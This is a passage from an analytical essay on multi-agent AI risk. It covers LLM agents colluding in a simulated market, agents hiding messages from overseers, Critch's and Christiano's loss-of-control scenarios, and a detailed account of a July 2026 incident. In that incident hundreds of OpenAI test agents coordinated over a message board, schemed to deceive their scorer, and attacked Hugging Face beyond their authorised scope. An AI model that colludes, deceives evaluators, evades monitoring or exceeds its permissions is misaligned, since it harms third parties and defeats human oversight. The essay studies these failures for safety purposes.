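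Competition could undermine these safeguards. Careful agents use more computing power and take longer, so customers may prefer careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more, but this works only if customers value the certificate or the market requires it.

The layers offer the most protection when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four independently misses 10 percent of dangerous events, only one event in 10,000 gets past them all. If several layers rely on copies of one model, a single trick could fool those layers together, and the share of events that get past all four could be much closer to one in ten.

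Tomašev and colleagues think a market may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can observe transactions more easily than an AI's internal reasoning. That advantage shrinks if agents hide messages to one another in their transactions. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, warn that agents could do this through the timing of their actions or patterns in their prices. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the patchwork itself, could also take control of the central infrastructure, such as the register of agents and the emergency stop, and turn it against everyone else.

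### Collusion in a simulated market

A companion paper tests whether rules and penalties can stop AI agents from colluding. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, take collusion to be one of three basic failures that Hammond and colleagues identified in 2025 in their work on multi-agent risks. In miscoordination, agents with compatible aims fail to work together, as when two agents each wait for the other's file. In conflict, agents with opposing aims harm one another, perhaps by bidding ever higher for the same computers. In collusion, agents work together at somebody else's expense. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

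- unequal information
- network effects
- selection pressures
- unstable dynamics
- difficulty in making commitments
- the emergence of new agents from groups
- security problems between agents

The experiment uses a Cournot market, in which companies decide how much to produce and the total determines the price. It follows an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, with two companies and two goods. Each company could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. The price of each good was:

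price = 100 − total quantity ÷ 2

If both companies compete in both goods, standard theory predicts a price of about 63 and a profit of about 1,444 per company in each round. If each company makes only the good it can produce more cheaply and leaves the other to its rival, the price rises to 70 and the profit to 1,800. In Lin and colleagues' study, AI agents divided the market this way without communicating directly.

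Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts included a ban on it. In the third, software monitored the market, warned agents that appeared to collude, and then fined or suspended them. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes with a different model for each company. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how much the companies specialised in and dominated particular goods, compared with what would be expected under competition.

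| Condition | Average rating | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Monitoring and penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is evidence against the hope that AIs from rival developers will automatically restrain one another.

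Penalties should deter collusion if:

probability of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ gain from collusion

A penalty with a 50 percent chance of being imposed would have to be at least 711 to offset a gain of 356. The experiment's lowest fine, 35 percent of the round's profit, would be too small at 630 in this example, but the next lowest, 75 percent, would be large enough at 1,350.

The institution issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in its 90 runs, yet nearly a quarter of those runs ended with strong or severe collusion. It may also have been less successful than the results suggest, because the monitoring software and the final rating both relied on measures of specialisation and concentration. An agent could learn to keep those two measures low while limiting competition in another way. The agents under the institution also received regular notices about their status and how to recover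 from penalties, so some of the improvement may have come from this guidance rather than the fines.

These market patterns don't prove that the agents intended to collude, but customers pay the higher price either way. Pierucci and colleagues stress that testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem. An agent that tries to earn a profit within the rules can seem acceptable until it meets another agent doing the same.

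### When one model can do the whole job

The patchwork hypothesis depends on groups reaching general intelligence before any single model does. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take people less than three hours. METR later estimated that limit at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. Tomašev and colleagues also gave an example in which four specialists search for filings, extract the figures, run the calculations and write the report. A single agent with the right tools can now do all of this.

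AGI might appear first in one model, even though companies may still use many agents because they are cheaper or faster. That would count against the hypothesis that AGI will first appear across many agents, but the safeguards would still be useful because several AGIs that traded with one another could also collude. If those AGIs were copies of one model, however, they would have less of the specialisation that the hypothesis relies on.

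### Agents that ignore fines or stay outside the market

A fine deters an agent only if the agent cares about losing the money. In the collusion experiment, the agents had instructions to maximise profit, which a fine reduced. An agent that wanted to copy itself onto a computer outside the market might willingly give up a $10,000 bond to do so. Pierucci and colleagues warn that models may develop goals their developers never intended and treat safety rules as obstacles. Fining the owner can still help, because the owner may correct or withdraw the agent. Cutting off the agent's access also works, whatever the agent wants, as long as it has no other route.

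Getting agents into such a market may be even harder. Agents already browse the web, send messages and use other companies' services, and many joined Moltbook without the safety certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose. A company whose agents can work freely has little reason to move them into a restricted market unless the law or its customers require it.

The market would also have to let its agents affect the outside world, because much of their value comes from doing so. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, since every useful connection is also a possible way out. They want people to approve important actions but doubt that people could keep up. If the agents proposed 100,000 important actions a day and each took two minutes to check, the market would need more than 400 reviewers, each working eight hours a day without a break. Controlled environments can also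 fail, as OpenAI found when agents in a test broke into Hugging Face (see "The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: one actor or many"). Some of the safeguards, such as verified owners, activity records and insurance, could also work on the open internet, but they would be easier to avoid there.

### Designing AI to cooperate

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026), Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, several of them Google DeepMind researchers, call for cooperation to become a basic principle of AI design. They object to training AI as if the rest of the world would not react to it. They imagine three AI booking systems that reserve more restaurant tables than their users need. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand appears to be high. Every system does what its developers asked, but by the end of the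 evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people have nowhere to eat.

A test on old booking records would miss this, because the restaurants in the records can't change their behaviour. Trivedi and colleagues therefore recommend tests in which the other participants learn and respond. They also want developers to design institutions along with the AI, for example by adjusting the rules and rewards as agents adapt.

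They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society finds arrangements that work well and avoids harmful ones. This process can include competition, so two companies that divide a market between them are not cooperating in this sense. The distinction may be hard to build into an agent, because one that is good at finding deals that benefit both sides may also be good at finding deals that hurt everybody else.

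Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition makes AI systems cooperative when the same partners meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish bad behaviour. They are replying to people who expect competition to be enough without special effort, because customers will abandon uncooperative systems. An AI company can retrain its agent or operate through another firm, which makes a bad reputation easier to escape. Trivedi and colleagues also cite other experiments in which AI pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level.

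Another objection is that one well-aligned AI would be safer than a crowd of AIs that nobody fully understands. Trivedi and colleagues answer that even a single AI would have to deal with people, institutions and other software that respond to its actions. This is a strong reply if those others can resist, but a singleton might overrule them. Trivedi and colleagues argue against that possibility on the grounds that people must be able to challenge important decisions, and that no AI should settle their disagreements about values for them. These are good reasons not to want a singleton, but they don't show that one would fail.

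Trivedi and colleagues also want AI to preserve people's ability to make decisions. In another of their examples, young radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while experienced ones get out of practice. Both groups increasingly confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI learns from their confirmations. The doctors still have the authority to overrule the AI, but they become less able to tell when they should.

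## Critch's production web: loss of human control that no system intends

A whole society could gradually lose control without any AI trying to take it, much as the radiologists come to rely on an AI's marked scans. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story in which humanity dies out, though no single person or machine causes it.

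### From management software to an economy without people

In the main version, events unfold over years:

1. Competing companies sell software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends better decisions. Managers soon find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it. Some firms replace even their chief executives.
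3. The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities trade mainly with one another, because they close deals faster. With robot factories they need nothing from anyone else. Critch calls this network the production web.
4. Software and robots replace almost all the workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Everyone can buy a wealth of goods at very low prices.
5. Banks are too slow for the web, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. Lawsuits fail because competition law asks whether consumers are worse off, and they seem not to be.
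6. People finally realise that the firms' objectives don't include human survival. By then the web is well defended and supplies their basic needs, so they can't stop it. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

No firm ever rules the others. In a faster version, the main actors are programs that hold money and make deals by themselves. Three of them build factories that build more factories, and they divide the Earth into three sectors to avoid a war. Critch thinks such factories may be more likely with many competitors than with a singleton, because competition favours whoever produces fastest.

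The story also works without an AI that seeks power. Each firm aims, roughly, to maximise production in its own industry. It may guard its factories, much as power companies already guard their plants. In one version, governments consider shutting the web down but give up because they would have to fight a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

### Robust agent-agnostic processes

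Critch calls what drives the story a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone.

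The process in the production web is competitive pressure to produce. The ending stays the same when Critch rewrites the story so that software replaces engineers before managers, or so that banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, says that roles and market structure, such as monopolies, unions and regulators, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do.

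A company in the web could be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, but the web as a whole need not be one, because nothing in it has to represent or rank outcomes for the whole. Critch also advises against treating these processes as agents.

An author can reach the same ending with different characters, so the rewritten versions don't show that real competition would be so hard to divert. Critch himself mentions research on industries in which competition has raised safety standards, so the pressure may be stronger in some industries than in others.

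### Christiano's two kinds of failure

Two years earlier, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had described two ways of losing control without a sudden takeover by one AI. The first happens because AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure. Suppose a city rewards its policing system for reducing reported burglaries. The system can prevent burglaries or make reporting them so tedious that victims give up. It will find both methods by trial and error, and the second may be cheaper. Christiano expects the same to happen with company profits, voters' approval and people's reported satisfaction with life.

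The second part concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to get more responsibility. Testers who reward systems for seeming helpful would also reward influence-seekers that seem helpful.

| | Measured targets | Influence-seeking systems |
|---|---|---|
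| **Cause** | People can't measure what they really want | Training or competition rewards systems that want influence |
| **Before control is lost** | The statistics improve while life may not | Systems behave well because it earns them trust |
| **How control ends** | Human reasoning slowly loses its effect on events | Many systems stop cooperating at once, perhaps during a war or cyberattack |

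Only the influence-seeking failure requires AI with goals of its own. An influence-seeker has to keep its aim when its assignment changes, while the policing system only has to be good at reducing a number for as long as the city targets that number. Christiano adds that the influence-seeker may be a pattern spread across many interacting systems, like a corrupt bureaucracy, so inspectors might not find it in any single model.

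Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he considers it very plausible that they would appear by default. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes this outcome more likely. However, developers improve systems gradually, and a system might learn the intended goal before it is clever enough to pursue influence in secret. The production web is closer to the failure he describes in which systems pursue measured targets, with production as the target.

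### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if AI improves only in small steps. People influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. In the United States, wages make up about 60 percent of economic output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so companies need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does the work, most people lose the income that gives companies a reason to sell to them.

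Culture has depended on people too, because an idea that ruined all its followers would soon have nobody to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues see a small exception in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of text can now make other companies' models behave similarly. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

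The link between taxation and representation shows the mechanism most clearly. Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from people's wages and spending. If half the population stops working for a year in protest, the government loses about £40 billion, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. Now suppose AI companies pay £90 billion and the population pays £10 billion. The same protest costs the government about £5 billion, and AI keeps the hospitals and power stations running, so the government has much less reason to negotiate.

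The obvious remedy, taxing the AI companies to pay everyone an income, protects people from poverty but makes them depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". Elections might continue, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring the results, especially if AI also replaced the soldiers and police officers who might refuse its orders.

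Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and often gives its citizens little say. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it became rich from oil and stayed democratic. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people and needs their work. Every country so far has needed its people's taxes or their work, so we can't tell from history whether democratic habits would be enough to keep a country democratic if it needed neither.

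People might remain comfortable in such a world. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but decide little, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure food, land or energy. They argue that relative disempowerment could become absolute, because people without influence can't protect what they have.

### Whether faithful AI would prevent it

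In the discussion of Critch's story, Christiano asked why shareholders would run out of food and water if the AI systems running their companies served them faithfully. Such systems could warn the board, and they would put as much effort into securing drinking water as into building factories.

Critch answered that the board might have told the system not to ask. If an automated chief executive consults its board for two days before each large deal while its rivals close deals in minutes, the board may tell it to stop, even though every board would prefer that all companies slowed down. Critch also warned that almost perfect alignment is very different from perfect alignment when a system makes many decisions. If each decision preserved 99.99 percent of what the owners valued, and the losses compounded, only about 37 percent would remain after 10,000 decisions.

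Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while leading them to their deaths is a central example of misalignment. I think he is right, because an AI that understood and cared about its owners' interests would not let them die of thirst to meet a production target. The production web is therefore less independent of ordinary alignment failures than it first appears.

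But a corporate AI that is perfectly faithful to its owners has no duty to anyone else, so it doesn't protect people who own no shares and whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that society can drift away from human interests even if every AI follows its specification. Ownership may not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

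### Whether people could coordinate to stop it

Another participant in the discussion thought governments would step in, because a few large powers control much of the world economy and can force companies to obey. If their AI advisers were honest, they would tell leaders that an unregulated race would kill everyone, including the leaders. On this view, the problem resembles nuclear war, which rivals have avoided so far because the danger to each of them is obvious.

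Gradual disempowerment may be more like climate change, in that there might be no single year in which stopping was clearly worthwhile, and countries that held back would lose income to those that didn't. In one version of Critch's story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. In the 2021 discussion, Critch put the chance of human extinction through such a race this century at 10 percent or more, compared with about 3 percent for a takeover by one power. By 2024, as Kulveit and colleagues report, he gave a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. These are personal judgements, and no model of the process supports either figure.

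In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the feedback that could slow it down, which is that people form movements and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America has demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Europe, China and the United States also have such different institutions that a uniform global decline seems unlikely. Jedlička expects conflict, possibly between people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost their jobs to those companies.

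This is a good objection to the forecast of a smooth decline, but it does less damage to the underlying argument. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, and answer that AI weakens the usual means of resistance. Strikes work best while employers need workers. The machine-breakers failed to stop mechanisation, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. Differences between regions help only if the cautious ones can remain secure and prosperous. Resistance would therefore have the best chance early, when people are still needed but may not yet feel threatened. In Critch's faster story, the automated organisations also give people free houses, cars and yachts, which leaves little public anger for a movement to build on.

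### Whether competition favours power-seeking

Critch worries that actors who want only more resources will outcompete those who also spend on human well-being. Christiano thinks this would happen very slowly. In a simple model, everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income people save. If the economy grows by a factor of G, the average saving rate is S and one group saves s, then:

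fraction of its original share that the group keeps = G^(s ÷ S − 1)

The table assumes that the economy grows 10,000-fold and that the average saving rate is 99 percent.

| The group saves | It keeps this much of its original share |
|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 1% |

Christiano estimated that a group that saves 95 percent would lose about half, somewhat more than this formula gives. If keeping people safe and comfortable costs a few percent of income, those who pay for it are at only a slight competitive disadvantage. Even the group that saves only half would be about 100 times richer than before, although it would own a much smaller part of the world. Its disempowerment would be only relative, unless prices of land or energy rose faster than its wealth.

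An AI can also grow fast without wanting power. One that serves its owners faithfully may reinvest nearly everything now and spend the proceeds on them later. Competition would favour such an AI because it reinvests, whatever its final goal.

However, the model assumes that everyone respects property rights. A system willing to bribe officials, hide its profits or seize a rival's data centre could gain far more than a few percentage points. Honest competitors might then copy its methods to survive, so this behaviour could spread even if no system started out seeking power. The same selection could happen within a single organisation, if the departments or subprograms best at winning resources gradually took over its decisions.

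Such concerns lead some people to doubt that a world with many powerful AI systems can stay stable. In SayIt's *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), a researcher known as plex raises them with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. Tang suggests that symbiogenesis, in which separate beings come to depend on one another and develop together, could be a counterforce. She cites Yuval Harari's claim that wheat and corn domesticated the farmers who grew them as an example of how a slower community can align a faster one. But the farmers needed the wheat, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI systems may eventually need nothing from people. The mutual dependence that symbiogenesis requires would then be gone.

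### Aligning the whole as well as the parts

Critch recommends that developers give each AI a strong aversion to harming or sidelining humans, and that governments reduce the competitive pressure that punishes careful companies. He thinks both are probably necessary. He adds that robust processes can be useful. Hospitals and air traffic control, for example, have routines that keep people safe even when staff change. Similar routines could make all companies check in with their boards at fixed intervals, so that none lost business by doing so.

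Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that represent ordinary people. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that limits on AI will mostly buy time. The more profitable a banned use of AI is, the harder companies will try to evade the ban, and a country that enforces it alone may fall behind.

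For this reason, some people conclude that the world needs an authority able to bind every major company and state. A treaty requiring human approval for military strikes would fall far short of a singleton. But competition can reduce human influence through taxation, hiring, policing and the media as well as through weapons. An authority that could limit competition in all these areas, and prevent any country from opting out, would control many of the things Bostrom mentions in his definition of a singleton.

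It would also face the problem it was meant to solve. If it were funded by a levy on AI companies and relied on AI inspectors to enforce its rules, it would need the public even less than an oil state does. To keep it answerable, its founders might have to make it depend on people, for example by having its funding lapse unless elected parliaments renewed it every year.

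## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: one actor or many

Critch's production web is a story about harm that no participant intends. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents jointly attacked Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Nearly all of them were instances of one model, so this real incident raises the question of whether many copies of a model are one agent or many.

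Early accounts described a single agent. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira's impression that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do. Four weeks later, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) put the number of agents at about 700. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

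### From a request for help to a joint attack

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. From 7 July it ran tens of thousands of agents, each a separate instance with its own task and budget. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The dates below come from Wijk and colleagues' report and OpenAI's technical report, both published on 26 August.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
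|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help where other agents can read it. Three hours later, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| 9 | A second agent, with the same task and a larger budget, takes over the first one's notes and begins to hand out work. |
| 11 | An agent posts a method of attack that works, and hundreds of agents join in. |
| 12 | At about 01:30 UTC, many agents stop running at the same moment. |
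| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the agents that remain. |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and informs Hugging Face. It tells the public the next day. |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them (688 according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*) took part in the attack. That is a little under 60 percent, but some of the others had stopped running before the attack began. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90 percent joined.

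Around 50 of those agents stayed out, though not necessarily because they objected. Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that judged the activity malicious and therefore kept out entirely. Even if OpenAI was running only 20,000 agents in the test, 94 percent of them never used the board.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote before acting. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, which covered only a minority of the activity. With those, they could identify the author for only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. With the larger set, they found a likely author for 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

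Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, search every transcript for signs that an agent had attacked Hugging Face or prepared to. The figure of 700 includes agents that did only preparatory work, and it depends on Sol, which made errors elsewhere in the analysis. Wijk and colleagues also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

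### What the agents were trying to achieve

In an ExploitGym task, a model must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into this way. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress traces the whole incident to roughly 200 impossible tasks.

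Agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the proof without solving the task. But they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI did not check the transcripts for this, and the agents could have earned a perfect score by just submitting the proof.

According to early news reports, the agents attacked Hugging Face to find answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They based this on Sol's classification of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July, in which an agent could have several motives.

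| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
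| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two motives. Sol judged the scorer to be the main motive for around 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. This ranking is uncertain because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal a solution or show how the scorer had treated that attempt, and because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

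The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Many were already convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to steal one. The board's main coordinator sent agents to look for a link between Hugging Face and the programs in the test. When they found none, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this of goal-directed behaviour when a means stops serving the goal, but the coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may simply have run out of budget.

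### Task, training or conversation

The task explains the agents' aim of passing but not their methods. The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and one agent noted that the user "only authorizes target server". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

Training may explain why the agents were willing to break the rules. About 95 percent of the attackers were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving one another notes when they could not reach a file they needed. One of their tasks involved a protein database, and an earlier agent had tried to get around its restrictions to complete a spreadsheet. Newsbeast reports that Jeffrey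 Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motives of AI agents, thinks the cheating outside hacking tests suggests that the behaviour may have deeper causes.

A rough comparison of the two models supports the same conclusion. The main set of transcripts covers 1,074 agents running on the internal model and 122 running on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95 percent of 700 attackers ran on the internal model, about 62 percent of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29 percent of Sol's. The difference might also come from when the agents ran or how large their budgets were. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants a full inquiry to examine whether particular training runs reinforced it.

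The target came from the agents' conversation. On 11 July the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent after one of them showed that the method worked. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". An experiment could separate the influence of the impossible task from that of peers by giving the same model impossible tasks without a message board, and solvable tasks with one.

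### What each description predicts

The agents might have been one model acting through many instances, a group agent that formed through messages, or separate agents that influenced one another. We would expect the record to look different in each case.

| | One model, many bodies | Group agent | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared plans** | Copies arrive at the same plan before they communicate. | Members follow a common plan even when they would prefer another. | A plan spreads because individual agents find it useful. |
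| **Division of labour** | Copies divide the work without bargaining. | Agents fill roles that others recognise. | Agents choose work that helps them. |
| **Dissent** | Copies rarely disagree. | Members object but accept a common decision. | Objectors go their own way. |
| **After members stop** | Any other copy can resume the work. | Successors take over the roles. | Activity fades as agents leave. |

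### One model acting through many bodies

Some of the evidence fits a single actor. Agents immediately understood terse messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because they ran on the same model and had similar tasks. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. After OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, agents built a new one within two days by a different method. No messages survived, so the habit of building message boards must have come from the model, the tasks or both.

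But the copies also had to persuade one another. Several projects needed an agent to volunteer for an experiment that would probably ruin that agent's chance of passing. One agent promised to volunteer, then tried to delay by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the volunteer could no longer pass anyway and that the results would help hundreds. The volunteer appears to have given in. A different agent proposed a risky experiment that others carried out, but cancelled its own version because the danger to its score was too great.

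Copies can have goals that sound identical but conflict. "Pass my task" refers to a different task for each copy. The copies had reason to work together while the same scorer blocked them all, but less reason when one had to fail for the others to learn something. If we count agents by their final goals, as Bostrom suggests, these were many agents.

The agents also sometimes doubted one another's identity. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July, agents began signing messages with cryptographic keys, and 19 of them sent 429 signed messages that day. The single-actor description also leaves out the Sol agents that joined the attack.

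### A group agent formed through messages

The board's long-running projects came closest to the work of a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. The main coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of the work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Other agents recruited volunteers, took charge of shared files, or told everyone to hold off while they made a change.

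Some agents treated the board as an authority. One considered emailing a researcher for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed. In another case, the agent responsible for a shared file went silent. A teammate with a copy looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when no one objected.

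The group also learned things that no single agent could. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot see what the scorer does next. With help from perhaps a dozen others, one agent left behind a script that reported part of the scorer's command to the board after the agent had submitted.

The rules were unreliable, however. One agent proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none arrived. More importantly, there is no sign that the board as a whole decided to attack Hugging Face. The main coordinator had given the attack little priority, and hundreds of agents changed course after reading about the successful method.

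The sudden stop on 12 July does not show whether the group depended on its leaders. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had gone by early that morning, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary members stopped at the same moment, and the attack had revealed little about the scorer, so any of these could explain the decline.

The board survived. On 13 July the remaining agents returned to an older project under a new coordinator, and agents that arrived later adopted the signed messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model used material that the earlier agents had left behind, but this does not make them members of the same group.

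### A crowd that influenced itself

The motives of the 100 agents in Sol's classification fit many separate actors better than a single one. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while nearly all mentioned information that might help them pass. Agents also interfered with one another. One told the others to wait, then complained that somebody had changed a shared file.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riders, which read everything and contribute nothing, although a crowd of self-interested agents should contain some. Agents usually shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task, and they rarely traded favours explicitly. Some of the volunteers for dangerous experiments had little to lose because they believed they had already lost their chance of passing, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer.

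Training in collaboration could explain this generosity. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated a stranger's request as an instruction. The attack is therefore best understood as many agents responding to a promising discovery, though most of them were copies with the same strong tendency to help. Some of their projects were organised well enough to count as the work of a short-lived group agent.

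### Retraining, cutting communication or stopping instances

If the incident was the work of one model, stopping a few hundred instances achieves little, because the next few hundred will behave the same way. The developer has to retrain or withdraw the model. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it. But Sol had also taken part, so withdrawing the internal model alone would not remove the whole problem.

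The obvious remedy for a group agent is to cut its communication. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. But a new board had appeared after the deletion on 6 July, which shows that such a measure can be temporary if the agents can find another channel. Cutting communication would also have prevented the veto on the email. OpenAI maintains that communication between agents is not inherently a problem.

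If the agents were a crowd, early action against individual agents could matter more. Stopping the first agent that posted a working attack might have prevented the rush, unless another agent was about to make the same discovery. Operators could also make it easier for an agent to object. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel and permission to declare a task impossible might have given OpenAI an earlier warning.

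OpenAI bears much of the responsibility whether the agents count as one actor or many, because it trained the models, set the tasks and ran the instances. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, staff traced suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board but advised that the test could continue. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

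Responsibility would be harder to assign if the 700 agents had belonged to 700 customers. Treating the agents as a single model would direct attention to the developer, while treating them as a crowd would make each customer answerable for one agent. If the group itself were treated as an agent, it would be hard to punish, because it had no money of its own and most of its members lasted only a few days.

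### One incident in a test

The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability and ran a huge number of agents at once, some for days. OpenAI did not intend the internal model for public use. The agents that found the board were usually those with impossible tasks, so the 90 percent figure describes agents already looking for a way to cheat. We can't infer from it how many copies of a model would join an attack in the middle of ordinary work.

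In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot. A commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation fits Bostrom's instrumental convergence and doesn't require a goal that outlasts the task. Investigators would need to know what the agents did once they could pass to find out whether they had such a goal, but many of the most important agents stopped suddenly on 12 July, probably before they had a chance to submit an answer.

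## Legal proposals: AI as a rights-holder, a regulated agent or a product

Hugging Face could not sue the agents that attacked it, because the law treats an AI system as property, not as someone who can own things or pay damages. Lawmakers in the EU and several US states want to keep it that way and place the duties on the people who make and use AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would instead let the most capable AI systems sign contracts, own property and sue, because they think this would make a war between humans and AI less likely. Intermediate proposals would regulate an AI more strictly the more agency it has.

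### A game that both sides lose

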